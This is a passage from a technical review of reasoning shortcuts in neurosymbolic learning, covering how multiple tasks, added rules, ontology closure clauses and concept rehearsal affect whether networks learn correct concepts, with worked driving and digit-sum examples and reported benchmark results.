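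Testing the whole symmetry group would catch these rotations, but when the training data are incomplete, more than one reading may be valid even if the group is trivial. Takemura and colleagues define a symmetry as a relabelling that turns every valid reading into a valid reading. A relabelling that turns the intended reading into a shortcut may turn other valid readings into invalid ones, in which case it is not a symmetry and the test would miss it.

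An example without the wrap-around shows this. Its one constraint is that the value of images of 1 must be one more than the value of images of 0. With the values 0, 1 and 2, two one-to-one readings satisfy the constraint, (0, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 0). A rotation turns the first into the second, but repeating it gives (2, 0, 1), which breaks the constraint because 0 is not one more than 2. The rotation is therefore not a symmetry. Only the identity is, yet the second reading is still a shortcut, because only the pair of images 0 and 1 appears in training. If the pair 1 and 2 also appeared with the same label, the second reading would fail.

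Shortcuts that merge concepts can go undetected in the same way. In the example from Marra and colleagues, two digits must add up to a third. If the training data contain every correct equation with digits from 0 to 9, the network must read 0 as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. If it reads 1 as v, it must read 2 as 2v, 3 as 3v, and so on up to 9 as 9v. Since 9v must also be a digit, v is either 0 or 1. The identity (v = 1) is the only one-to-one solution, so the symmetry group is trivial. But a network that reads every image as 0 (v = 0) still fits the data, because no training example shows a false equation.

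### What learning theory adds

The results so far describe perfect solutions. Learning theory gives closely related conditions for finite data and networks that still make some errors.

In *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) study a classifier that predicts a value for each of M objects separately, and a known function that turns the M values into a label. They call the function M-unambiguous if M copies of one value never get the same label as M copies of another, which is the condition on equal digits from above. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for learning the values under every distribution of the data.

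The condition is necessary because the data might contain only a single image, in which case each training example consists of M copies of it. If a wrong value then produces the same label as the right one, no number of examples will reveal the mistake. Sufficiency depends on Wang and colleagues drawing the M objects independently. Any digit that occurs at all will then sometimes be paired with itself, so nobody has to collect equal pairs separately.

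The theorem holds for any known label function, so it applies to a list of labels from several tasks. For any two different values a and b, at least one task must give the pairs (a, a) and (b, b) different labels. For the ten digits, predicting the remainder of a sum after division by 3 does not meet this condition, and neither does predicting the remainder after division by 5. The two tasks together do, because their labels determine the remainder after division by 15, which is different for each sum of two equal digits (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18).

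The condition also limits the damage from imperfect training. For two digits, let R be the share of images that the network misreads. There are 90 possible kinds of error, each consisting of a true value and a wrong one. Two independently drawn images show the same kind of error with probability at least R²/90, and then the label is wrong. It follows that

R ≤ √(90 × share of wrong labels).

If one label in 10,000 is wrong, the concept error is guaranteed to be below 9.5%, but if one in 100 is wrong, it is only guaranteed to be below 95%. This bound grows with the square root of the label error rate. For M objects, the square root becomes an M-th root, so the guarantee weakens as more objects share a label.

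Sums have a tighter bound than this general one. Changing one digit always changes the sum, and when errors are rare, a misread digit is usually paired with a correctly read one. Wang and colleagues show that the concept error then falls in proportion to the label error. Products lack this property, because misreading a digit that is multiplied by zero does not change the result. Two tasks can therefore both identify the concepts in the limit, yet differ in how accurate a nearly perfect score guarantees the concepts to be.

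Using a separate network for each position weakens the guarantee. If the left digit is always 1 and the right digit is always 7, one network can read 1 as 7 while the other reads 7 as 1, and every sum will still be correct. Wang and colleagues exclude this by assuming that each network correctly reads at least a fixed share of its inputs. A small set of directly labelled images can ensure this.

He and Li drop the requirement that learning succeed under every distribution. They show that a task is learnable exactly when its constraint problem has a unique solution. This result depends on which combinations of concepts the data contain, and it assumes that the network already separates different digits and groups equal ones, so it only has to learn which value to assign to each group.

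He and Li tested combined tasks on remainders of the sum of two digits. The number of valid one-to-one readings follows from the equations:

| Task | Valid readings | Digits whose value is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 2 | 28,800 | 10 |
| Remainder after division by 3 | 864 | 10 |
| Remainder after division by 4 | 144 | 10 |
| By 2 and by 3 | 16 | 8 |
| By 3 and by 4 | 1 | 0 |

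The remainders after division by 2 and by 3 together determine the remainder after division by 6. The digits 0 and 6 have the same remainder, as do 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9. The network can exchange the digits within each of these four pairs, which gives 2⁴ = 16 readings, but it can't exchange 4 or 5 with any other digit. The remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine the remainder after division by 12, which is different for each of the ten digits, so none can be exchanged.

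This last combination fails the test of Wang and colleagues, since two zeros and two sixes add up to 0 and 12, and both sums are divisible by 3 and by 4. If the data contained only zeros, a network could read them all as sixes. The tasks still rule out this shortcut when all digits appear together, because shifting one value by 6 means shifting all of them, and a 4 would have to become a 10, which is not a digit.

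When several readings remain, He and Li bound the average concept error by the share of uncertain digits. For division by 2 and by 3, this bound is 80%, which is loose. If the 16 readings are equally likely and all digits are equally common, each uncertain digit is wrong half the time, so the average error is 40%.

For a unique solution, they also estimate how much data is needed. Let κ be the smallest probability of any concept combination and |B| the number of combinations. The concept error stays below ε if the number of examples exceeds

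(1/κ) × log(|B|/ε).

With 100 equally likely pairs of digits and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 920 examples, roughly enough for every pair to appear. A real network may need many more, because the bound doesn't include the examples needed to learn to tell the digits apart.

The overview by Marconato and colleagues reports a measure that makes no such assumption about the network. Yang and colleagues introduced this measure, called knowledge complexity, in 2024. It is the average number of concept vectors that a training label rules out. If this average is less than the total number of vectors minus one, some network predicts every label correctly but has an infinite concept loss. In the driving example, with all four vectors equally common, the car's rule scores 1.5 out of 3. Adding either the alarm or the ambulance raises the score to 2.5, and all three rules together reach 3. The measure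 shows partial progress that the theorem doesn't, since one confident error about a single kind of scene is enough to make the concept loss infinite.

Another example in Takemura and colleagues shows how much the assumption of one-to-one readings matters. A network learns the digits 0 to 4 from the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The correct reading is the only one-to-one reading that gets all four sums right. But a network that may give two digits the same value can also get them right by reading 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. The proof of uniqueness therefore applies to a network only if its training also makes it give the five digits different values.

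## What do extra rules in a single knowledge base add?

A developer could require different digits to have different values by adding a rule to the knowledge base, without collecting new labels. But whether an added rule removes shortcuts depends on the rules and labels already in place. It may follow from the existing rules, state something new about the concepts, or introduce a label that the training data must supply.

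### Rules that already follow

The driving rule implies that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian. Suppose the engineers add this as a second rule. A concept vector and a label satisfy the longer knowledge base exactly when they satisfy the shorter one. DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss therefore add up the probabilities of the same vectors as before. Every network has the same loss and gradients as before, and all 27 maps still fit.

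### Rules that say something new about the concepts

The overview by Marconato and colleagues gives an example of a rule that does remove shortcuts. The example adds a third concept, a green light, which has no effect on whether the car stops, and a rule that red and green lights never appear together. The shortcut that exchanges red lights and pedestrians would label an image of a green light and a pedestrian as a green light and a red light, which the new rule forbids. The new rule therefore removes this shortcut, provided that the training data contain such an image. If the extractor's only possible error were to mix up its three outputs, the driving rule would allow two arrangements, and adding the new rule would leave only the correct one.

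A whole-input extractor has more freedom. Of the eight vectors of three binary concepts, six obey the new rule. Suppose all six occur in training, and two of them mean "go" and four mean "stop". Without the rule, the extractor can map each "stop" vector to any of six outputs, so 2² × 6⁴ = 5,184 maps fit. With the rule, only four of those outputs remain, so 2² × 4⁴ = 1,024 maps fit. No true rule about these concepts can lower the number further, because it has to allow every vector that occurs, and the network can still map any "stop" vector in the data to any other. If every possible vector occurs in training, a true rule about the concepts forbids nothing, so it removes no maps. An extra task can do more, because it can give different labels to two situations that both occur.

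Marconato and colleagues call this strategy knowledge editing. It needs no annotations, but they say it is not guaranteed to reduce the number of shortcuts, and they report no test of it on the benchmarks they survey. They also point out that some knowledge bases cannot be edited, since a changed rule of addition would no longer be addition.

A rule's effect also depends on how it enters the loss. Suppose an image shows a green light and a pedestrian, and the network is certain of both but also gives a red light probability 0.9. It then assigns 0.9 to a forbidden vector, with both red and green, and 0.1 to the true one. The Semantic Loss counts only the allowed vector, so the penalty is −log 0.1, or about 2.3, and training corrects the error. The formula that the overview gives for probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog also divides by the total probability of the allowed vectors, so that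 the label probabilities add up to 1. Here that gives "stop" a probability of 0.1/0.1 = 1, so the loss is zero even though the network gives an impossible vector probability 0.9. Developers have to leave out the division or give the rule its own loss term if the rule is to shape the concepts.

A rule may teach the network nothing even when it has a proper loss term. Takemura and Inoue (2026) showed this with handwritten digits in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*. They removed the label from every image of a 6 and supplied the rule that an image that reads as 9 when turned upside down is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by never reading a rotated 6 as 9. DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and NeurASP, which combines neural networks with a form of logic programming, gave an answer other than 9 for 94 to 100% of rotated sixes and recognised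 none of the upright ones. Logic Tensor Networks recognised 7.8% of the upright sixes. DeepStochLog, a system based on probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7%, and Takemura and Inoue's method, which encodes the rules as matrices, recognised 92.3%. All the systems used the same rule, so the large differences come from how each one trains with it.

### Rules that come with a new label

The ambulance's rule could also go into the car's knowledge base. Without labels for the ambulance's correct decision, the same 27 maps still fit, because each concept vector implies one decision for the ambulance and there is nothing to check it against. Once the training data include those labels, only four maps fit, as in joint training. A rule of this sort removes shortcuts only when its labels are recorded, and adding the rule with its labels is the same as adding a task.

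### Why implied rules can still change training

Fuzzy logic computes a formula's degree of truth from how it is written, so logically equivalent formulas can have different degrees. For example, "red light or pedestrian" is equivalent to "red light, or no red light but a pedestrian". If both concepts have the value 0.5, the product operators used by Logic Tensor Networks give the first formula 0.75 and the second 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.625. Probabilistic logic gives both formulas 0.75.

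Repeating a rule is the simplest way to add an implied one, and its effect depends on the fuzzy "and". Suppose a rule holds to degree 0.6 and the knowledge base states it twice:

- The product operator multiplies the degrees, which gives 0.36.
- The Łukasiewicz operator adds them and subtracts 1, which gives 0.2. If the rule appears three times, the result is 0, and small changes to the network no longer affect it, so the rule provides no gradient.
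- The Gödel operator takes the smaller degree, which is still 0.6.

Developers can also choose how to turn a degree of truth into a loss. *T-Norms Driven Loss Functions for Machine Learning* (2019) derives the loss from the same function that generates the fuzzy "and", so the same formula gives different losses under different operators. For the product operator, the loss is the negative logarithm of the degree of truth, so stating a rule twice doubles its weight. The number of rules of each type matters for the same reason. *A fuzzy loss for ontology classification* (2024) weights "every A is a B" rules and "no A is a B" rules separately, partly to compensate for one type being more common than the other.

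An implied rule can also supply a gradient that the original rules lack. Suppose a knowledge base contains the rules "every pedestrian is a person" and "every person is an obstacle", and the loss for "every A is a B" is a(1 − b), where a and b are the network's values for A and B. If the network outputs 1 for pedestrian and 0 for both person and obstacle, the second rule has zero loss and can't raise the obstacle value until the person value rises. The implied rule "every pedestrian is an obstacle" has a loss of 1 and raises the obstacle value immediately. This may speed up training, but it doesn't make the concepts more likely to be correct, because the implied rule raises the output called "obstacle" whatever that output has learned to detect.

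Such details of a loss can matter. Takemura and Inoue trained networks on sums of two digits with the same rules but different fuzzy operators, and digit accuracy was 91.7% with the product operator, 87.5% with Łukasiewicz and 82.9% with Gödel. *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (2021) also found a version of the product operator best. Learning with the Łukasiewicz operator worked there only after its "and" was made less strict, because the original "and" gives a useful signal only when the network already assigns high probabilities to the correct labels. Each extra rule joined by the original "and" makes this problem worse.

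Another experiment by Takemura and Inoue comes close to testing implied rules directly. It starts from the earlier example in which four sums, such as 2 + 3 = 5, allow three readings of the digits 0 to 4. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct one. The further equations 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 then follow from the first five, since the same network reads every digit, yet digit accuracy kept changing when the researchers added them:

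| System | Five equations | With 0 + 3 = 3 | With 0 + 4 = 4 | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix method | 68.3% | 80.1% | 81.8% | 99.5% |
| NeurASP, compact rules | 41.1% | 91.5% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1% | 19.4% | 23.2% | 27.1% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |

The redundant equations clearly helped two of the systems. But each equation also came with labelled pairs of images, and a 3 next to a 0 is an easier example to learn from than a 3 next to an uncertain 2. So the improvement may come from the data rather than the logic.

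A second version of the NeurASP program, which lists the digit pairs one by one, reached 97.4% on the five equations, compared with 41.1% for the compact version. Listing pairs can add information, so the gap may not be due to wording alone. For example, the printed rules for the matrix method require a sum of 5 to be a 2 followed by a 3, although addition would also allow a 4 followed by a 1. None of these experiments adds an implied rule while holding everything else fixed, so it is unclear whether implied rules improve the concepts.

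### One conjoined loss or several separate ones

A developer with several rules can compute one loss for their conjunction or add up a separate loss for each rule. As with joint training, both losses are zero for exactly the same networks. For other networks they differ, because the probability that two rules both hold is usually not the product of their separate probabilities.

In a simple example, two independent bits are each 1 with probability 0.5, and the rules are "at least one bit is 1" and "not both bits are 1". Each rule fails in one of four equally likely cases, so each holds with probability 0.75. Adding the negative logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.5625 and a loss of about 0.58. But both rules hold only when exactly one bit is 1, which has probability 0.5, so the conjoined loss is about 0.69. When both bits' probabilities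 are exactly 0.5, both losses have zero gradient. Once the probabilities differ slightly, both losses push them further apart, and the gradient of the conjoined loss is 1.5 times as large.

The sum of the separate losses is lower than the conjunction's loss here because the rules fail in different cases. With overlapping rules, the sum is higher. For example, if the knowledge base states "at least one bit is 1" twice, the conjunction still has probability 0.75, but the separate losses again correspond to a probability of 0.5625. A rule already implied by the others can therefore affect training, even in a purely probabilistic system, if it has its own loss term.

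These differences shrink as training succeeds. If two rules each hold with probability 0.99, both hold together with probability between 0.98 and 0.99, and multiplying their probabilities gives 0.9801. The choice between the two losses mainly affects early training, when the network may settle on one of several readings.

### Using each value exactly once

In the two-concept driving example, the one-to-one rule would exclude the 21 maps that merge scenes but keep the six that rearrange them, including the one that swaps red lights and pedestrians.

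Takemura and colleagues measured the effect of the rule on eight tasks from rsbench, a collection of benchmarks for reasoning shortcuts. They used a logic solver to list the shortcuts with and without the rule and stopped each search at 10,000 solutions.

| Task | Shortcuts without the rule | Shortcuts with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 0 |
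| MNIST-XOR | 1 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR (geometric objects) | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky (geometric figures) | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

On the first three digit tasks, nearly every shortcut gave two digits the same value. The only shortcut for MNIST-XOR, the exclusive-or task, flips every bit. Flipping the bits still uses each value once, so the rule cannot exclude it.

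The driving figures are less informative because Takemura and colleagues described each task with only eight hand-made examples. A real data set would contain more combinations and could exclude more maps. The search also stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts, so any reduction that left more than that would not show up. For Kandinsky, they cut the number of concepts from 18 to 8 to keep the search manageable.

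A solver produced these counts, and enforcing the rule in a trained network is harder. The rule applies to how a network reads the whole data set, so no single image can violate it, and it can't simply be added to a knowledge base that the system checks one input at a time. This is also why it can remove the shortcuts in an addition task even though the rule of addition has nothing in it to change.

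Marconato and colleagues describe a reconstruction penalty that encourages a similar result by requiring the network to redraw its input from the concepts. A network that labels both 3 and 5 as 4 cannot reconstruct both digits from that label. The researchers consider the penalty impractical for complex scenes such as driving images. It also would not prevent a network from swapping the labels of two digits.

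### Closing an ontology

An ontology is a formal description of the categories in a field and the relations between them. Many large ontologies, including the Gene Ontology and the medical vocabulary SNOMED CT, use a language called OWL 2 EL, which restricts what rules can express to keep reasoning fast. Its rules can express that every 2 is even and prime, but not that every image shows one of the ten digits, because that needs an "or" in the conclusion.

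This gap matters when a network has to learn digits from their properties. If the only label says that an image is even, a network that recognises no digit at all violates none of the rules. Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Moose*, present a method that turns such an ontology into a probabilistic loss and can add three types of closure clause:

- Mutual exclusion says that no image shows two different digits.
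- Covering says that every image shows at least one digit.
- Reverse implications run from properties back to a digit. For example, a number that is even and prime must be 2.

For ten digits this means up to 45 + 1 + 10 = 56 clauses per image. They add no new labels, but together they narrow down which digits the existing labels allow. With mutual exclusion and covering, "even" leaves the five digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and "even and prime" leaves only 2.

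Mashkova and colleagues trained networks with and without these clauses. In one experiment, each example was a single image with some of its properties. In the other two, each example was a pair of images whose digits differed by a known step, either 1 or 2, with 0 following 9.

| Training examples | Digit accuracy with closure | Digit accuracy without closure |
|---|---|---|
| Single images | 48.1% | 21.7% |
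| Pairs one step apart | 74.6% | 17.4% |
| Pairs two steps apart | 96.1% | 9.4% |

Guessing would give 10%. The researchers removed all three types of clause for the single images, and mutual exclusion and covering for the pairs. The relations between images help most when the network must already choose one digit per image, because the choice for one image then determines the other.

Many systems build the same information into the network. DeepProbLog, for example, normally uses an output layer for digits whose ten probabilities add up to 1, which enforces mutual exclusion and covering. Adding the clauses to such a system would change little. Mashkova and colleagues also needed no closure clauses for an ontology of pizzas, because the type of pizza and the original rules already determined the toppings.

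### Plausible rules that are false

Closure clauses are safe only if the list of categories is complete. If the list covers only digits but some images show letters, the covering clause forces the network to label each letter as a digit. The one-to-one rule fails when two kinds of image need the same concept. For example, upright and horizontal traffic lights look different, but both can show a red light.

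The rule that red and green lights never appear together can fail at a large junction, where a dashcam may record a red light for one lane and a green light for another. Suppose the training data includes such images, along with every other combination of the three concepts. The car must stop for the red light, so the label is "stop". The true concept vector contains both lights, which the added rule forbids. A network that outputs the true concepts therefore gives this image's label probability 0, and its loss is infinite.

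A network that leaves out the green light does not have this problem. Each of the six "stop" vectors in the data can map to any of the four vectors that the rule allows, and each of the two "go" vectors can map to either of two. This gives 4⁶ × 2² = 16,384 maps that get every label right and satisfy every rule, none of which is the identity. Training can therefore reach zero loss and perfect label accuracy with no sign that the rule is wrong.

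Takemura and colleagues' checking algorithm would report the conflict if a developer gave it an example scene with both lights. Their driving tests used eight hand-made examples, and a set that small could easily omit such an unusual scene.

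## When does the guarantee fail?

The guarantee of joint training can fail even when all the rules are correct, for instance when each task has its own data, the tasks arrive one at a time, or some of the labels are random.

### Separate inputs for each task

When the car's labels and the ambulance's labels come from different sets of images, each rule constrains the network only on the images in its own set.

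Suppose the car's images never show a pedestrian and the ambulance's images always do. Together the two sets contain all four kinds of scene, but each kind has only one label:

| Red light | Pedestrian | Label in the data | Outputs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | car goes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | car stops | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | ambulance stops | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | ambulance stops | 2 |

A whole-input extractor can fit these data with 1 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 concept maps, compared with four when every image has both labels. One of the 12 misreads a red light as a pedestrian whenever the road is empty, so an ambulance using this network would wait at an empty crossing. Training cannot expose this error because the data include no label for what an ambulance should do at a red light without a pedestrian.

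Collecting all four kinds of scene for both vehicles may not solve the problem. Suppose the car's bonnet is visible at the bottom of its images, while the ambulance's camera sits higher and shows only the road. A network can use the bonnet to tell the vehicles apart and apply a separate concept map to each one's images. Any of the 27 maps that fit the car's rule can be paired with any of the 16 that fit the ambulance's, which gives 432 combinations. In some of them, the network still swaps red lights and pedestrians in every image from the car.

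The counting theorem does not cover such networks, because it applies only to those that give the same output for all images with the same true concepts. This matters little when every image has labels for every task, because each map must then fit all the tasks, even if the network may switch maps when an image shows a bonnet. When the tasks have separate inputs, one map has to fit only the car's rule and the other only the ambulance's.

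Giving some images both labels reduces this freedom. If the car's images of a red light without a pedestrian are also labeled "ambulance goes", the network must read those scenes correctly, and the number of maps for the car's camera falls from 27 to 1 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. Adding the ambulance's label to the car's other scenes reduces it to 4. This works only if the network can't distinguish the images with two labels from the rest.

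Per-object extractors have a similar problem when the tasks involve different objects. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) give the example of a network that has to decide whether two objects have the same colour. The first task contains only grey and red objects, and the second only green and blue ones. The network must separate grey from red and green from blue, but it may treat grey and green as one colour.

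With four colour values, each task allows 4 × 3 = 12 readings of its two colours, so 144 readings fit both tasks. If the data included every pairing of the four colours, only the 4! = 24 readings that give each colour a different value would fit. Of those, 23 would still be wrong, because a rule about sameness cannot determine which colour is called red.

The full benchmark has ten colours, split into five tasks of two colours each. Telling all ten apart requires examples of all 45 colour pairs, but the five tasks supply only five. About 5.9 billion (90⁵) colour readings fit these tasks, compared with about 3.6 million (10!) if all the pairs occurred.

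Another of their benchmarks shows that a second task can determine all of its own concepts without helping to determine the others. The first task consists of four sums of even digits: 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. The second contains all sums of two odd digits, which determine every odd digit. But it contains no even digits, so it removes none of the first task's shortcuts.

The value the network gives to a 4 determines the values of the other four even digits. A 4 can be read as anything from 4 to 9, so six readings fit. In one of them, the network reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3. Marconato and colleagues often found this reading in trained networks, including networks trained on both tasks at once. They attribute it to handwritten 4s looking like 9s.

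### Tasks that arrive one after another

In continual learning, a network trains on a sequence of tasks and can store only a few examples from earlier ones. It tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training in sequence mainly minimises the latest task's loss rather than the sum of all the losses.

Forgetting occurs even when the tasks together allow no shortcut. Marconato and colleagues showed this with a sequence of nine addition tasks. The first contains pairs of digits that add up to 0 or 1, the second pairs that add up to 2 or 3, and so on up to 16 and 17. Small digits disappear from the later tasks. DeepProbLog recognised about 99% of digits when trained on all nine tasks together, but only 6.7% after training on them in order without protection against forgetting.

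A common protection is replay, which keeps training the network on stored examples. One version, dark experience replay, also stores the earlier network's outputs for the labels and trains the new network to match them. It raised digit accuracy on the nine tasks to 81.3%.

Replaying labels works less well when shortcuts exist. Suppose a network has learned the even digits correctly, with the help of some concept supervision, and now trains on the odd ones. Its outputs may drift towards odd values, so that it reads a 4 as a 9 and a 6 as a 1. Once this has happened, replaying the stored example 4 + 6 = 10 does not correct it, because 9 + 1 is also 10, so the network has lost the correct concepts but still predicts the old labels correctly.

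Marconato and colleagues counter this with concept rehearsal, in a method they call COOL. It stores the concept probabilities that the earlier network gave for each saved input. The new network then pays a penalty for departing from them:

penalty = a × KL(new concepts, stored concepts) − b × log p(correct label).

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. The developer chooses the weights a and b. If a 4 turns into a 9, the first term rises even though the sum is still correct.

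Marconato and colleagues also proved why stable concepts protect the older tasks. After t tasks, the average loss over all of them is at most

(1/t) × new loss + ((t − 1)/t) × (old network's loss on earlier tasks + γ × change in concepts).

The constant γ depends on the model, the rules and the data, and it becomes large if either network gives some correct label a very low probability. The bound holds no matter how the rules change from task to task. But it applies to label loss, so it doesn't guarantee that the rehearsed concepts were correct.

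For that reason, COOL also uses annotated concepts for a small share of the examples in each task. The table compares it with dark experience replay trained with the same annotations. The first three columns of results show concept accuracy after the last task. The last column shows label accuracy on combinations that never occurred in training, such as an even digit plus an odd one.

| Benchmark and method | Concepts, no annotations | Concepts, 1% annotated | Concepts, 10% annotated | New combinations, 10% annotated |
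|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd digits, label replay | 19.6% | 49.3% | 49.5% | 6.8% |
| Even and odd digits, COOL | 24.1% | 77.7% | 80.2% | 57.1% |
| Coloured shapes, label replay | 7.7% | 19.1% | 19.2% | 26.1% |
| Coloured shapes, COOL | 8.5% | 85.9% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

Label replay scored about one half on the two-task benchmark and about one fifth on the five-task benchmark, roughly what a network would score if it read only the latest task's concepts correctly. Ten times as many annotations made almost no difference, because the network kept overwriting what it had learned from them. With rehearsal, about 30 annotated examples per digit task and 12 per shape task were enough for a large improvement.

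Without annotations, rehearsal did not help. The differences of a few points in the table are well within the variation between runs, and a network that has learned a shortcut will rehearse that shortcut.

Anyone choosing a method by label accuracy on the digit benchmark would have picked the wrong one. With 10% of examples annotated, label replay classified 77.5% of the sums from the two tasks correctly and COOL classified 70.7%, although COOL had much better concepts.

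One advantage of fixed rules in continual learning is that the network cannot forget them. On the nine addition tasks, Marconato and colleagues also tested a model that learned how to combine the digits instead of using the rule of addition. With label replay, its label accuracy was only 18.6%, compared with 68.3% for DeepProbLog, even though it had concept annotations for 10% of the examples and DeepProbLog had none.

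### Rules that the model has to learn

Models that learn their rules as well as their concepts can have more shortcuts, because a wrong rule can compensate for wrong concepts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues extended the theory to this case in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025). They call this combination of a wrong rule and wrong concepts a joint reasoning shortcut.

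A learned concept has no name until someone inspects it, so the definition counts a solution as correct even if it reorders the concepts or renames the values of each one, as long as the learned rule undoes the change. For example, the network may output 1 for "no pedestrian" if the rule treats 1 that way. Any other pair of a concept map α and a learned rule β that fits the training labels is a joint shortcut.

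The number of deterministic joint shortcuts is therefore the number of pairs (α, β) that fit, minus the number of correct ones. Bortolotti and colleagues proved that, for models with the extremality property, if this number is zero, there are no shortcuts among mixtures of pairs either.

The formula can be applied to the driving example. A learned rule assigns "go" to k of the four concept vectors and "stop" to the others. The true "go" scene can then map to any of k vectors, and each of the three "stop" scenes to any of 4 − k, so k × (4 − k)³ maps fit. Adding this up over all possible rules gives

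4 × 27 + 6 × 16 + 4 × 3 = 216 pairs.

Eight of them are correct, because the two concepts can appear in either order and each can be negated. That leaves 208 joint shortcuts, compared with 26 shortcuts when the rule is fixed. The same calculation for several tasks, when every image has all the labels, gives:

| Tasks | Shortcuts with fixed rules | Joint shortcuts with learned rules |
|---|---|---|
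| Car | 26 | 208 |
| Car and ambulance | 3 | 112 |
| Car, ambulance and alarm | 0 | 16 |

The three tasks identify both concepts when the rules are fixed, but not when the model also has to learn the rules. In one of the 16 remaining solutions, the first output means "exactly one hazard is present" and the second means "there is a pedestrian". The model can still learn correct rules for these outputs. The car stops if either output is 1, the ambulance stops if the second is 1, and the alarm sounds if the second is 1 and the first is 0. However, the model has no separate concept of a red light.

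An extractor that reads the whole input can learn any map that gives each concept vector its own output. Whatever the task, a learned rule can undo that map and then apply the true rule. Two binary concepts have 24 such maps. Only eight keep the concepts separate, and adding tasks can't remove the other 16.

A per-object extractor avoids this difficulty. If it gives every digit a different value, it can at worst rename the digits consistently, which the definition allows. Extra tasks can then help by forcing the network to distinguish all the digits.

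Bortolotti and colleagues recommend training on several tasks as one way to reduce joint shortcuts, citing the 2023 result for fixed rules. They warn that enough varied tasks may be hard to collect. Their main experiments test other remedies but also show how much the information in the labels matters. They measured quality with the F1 score, which balances missed and false detections and has a maximum of 100.

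A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts and then learns to infer the label from them. Researchers trained one on sums of two digits without concept annotations. After they matched its outputs to digits, it scored 99 on concepts and 100 on the learned rule. When the label was only whether the sum was even or odd, the same type of model scored 90 on labels, 9 on concepts and 54 on the rule. On this task, Deep Symbolic Learning, a method that learns its rule as a table, used only about two of the ten available digit values, which is all parity requires.

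Correct concepts do not guarantee a correct rule either. In another experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues trained on digit pairs but left out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit the remaining pairs by reading even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtracting the second value from the first. On the missing pairs this gives −1, which is not a valid label. Without extra supervision, the bottleneck model scored 1 on those pairs. Annotating every concept raised the score to 40, and adding direct training of the rule on true concepts and their labels raised it to 97.

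### Labels that the concepts do not determine

The proof for joint training also assumes that the true concepts determine every label. Suppose the rules require a car to go at a green light and stop at a red one but allow either at yellow, and that drivers in the training data stopped at 70% of yellow lights. The version of DeepProbLog that Marconato and colleagues analyse in their 2023 proofs gives equal probability to all the labels that the rules allow, so it would give stopping at yellow a probability of 50%.

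A network that recognises a yellow light with certainty then gives "stop" probability 0.5, and its average log-likelihood on these images is log 0.5, or about −0.69. It can raise this by assigning some probability to the wrong colour. If it outputs "yellow" with probability 0.6 and "red" with probability 0.4, the probability of "stop" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7. This matches the drivers' behaviour and gives the best possible log-likelihood, about −0.61. A network that outputs "red" with probability 0.7 and "green" with probability 0.3 does equally well without ever detecting a yellow light.

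No single colour reaches this optimum, because green, yellow and red give "stop" probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. Every optimal solution is a mixture of outputs that are not optimal on their own. Marconato and colleagues proved that such solutions can exist when the concepts don't determine the labels, and that they may be the only optimal ones, so counting deterministic maps would miss them.

The developer could change the rule's probability of stopping at yellow from 0.5 to 0.7. The true concept would then be optimal again, but so would the mixture of red and green.

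A second task can help, although not in the way the proof describes. For example, the second task might require a warning lamp to come on exactly when the light is yellow. If both losses have equal weight, the best solution is to recognise yellow with certainty. The loss for stopping then stays above its own minimum, so the joint optimum is a compromise. This optimum also depends on the relative weights of the tasks. If the lamp's loss has less than 0.4 times the weight of the stopping loss, the best solution still gives some probability to red. At a weight of 0.2, that probability is one sixth.

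A related problem arises when the image does not determine the concepts. If fog hides the pedestrians, and 30% of foggy scenes contain one, the network's best output is "pedestrian" with probability 0.3. The car's labels alone would allow the network to predict a red light instead, but the ambulance's labels still rule this out. However, the lowest possible loss is no longer zero, and the developer may not know what it is, so a high loss could come from the fog or from poor training.

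### Training that stops short of the optimum

Two tasks can conflict before training reaches the lowest possible loss. Suppose an image shows a red light and no pedestrian, so the car should stop and the ambulance should go, but the network assigns probability 0.01 to a red light and 0.5 to a pedestrian. The car's loss pushes the pedestrian probability up, because a pedestrian would explain the stop, while the ambulance's loss pushes it down almost as strongly.

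The solution is to raise the probability of a red light. But the sigmoid, the usual output function for a yes/no concept, has a small gradient when the probability is close to 0. Here it is about one seventeenth of what it would be if the network had started at 0.5 for both concepts. Training can therefore stall for a long time with both labels at a probability of about 0.5.

During such a stall, the task weights affect the concepts. If the ambulance's loss counts five times, the pedestrian probability settles near one sixth instead of one half, and the car's correct label has a probability of only about 0.17. A stalled network has a visibly high loss, unlike one that has learned a shortcut, so the developer can see that something is wrong.

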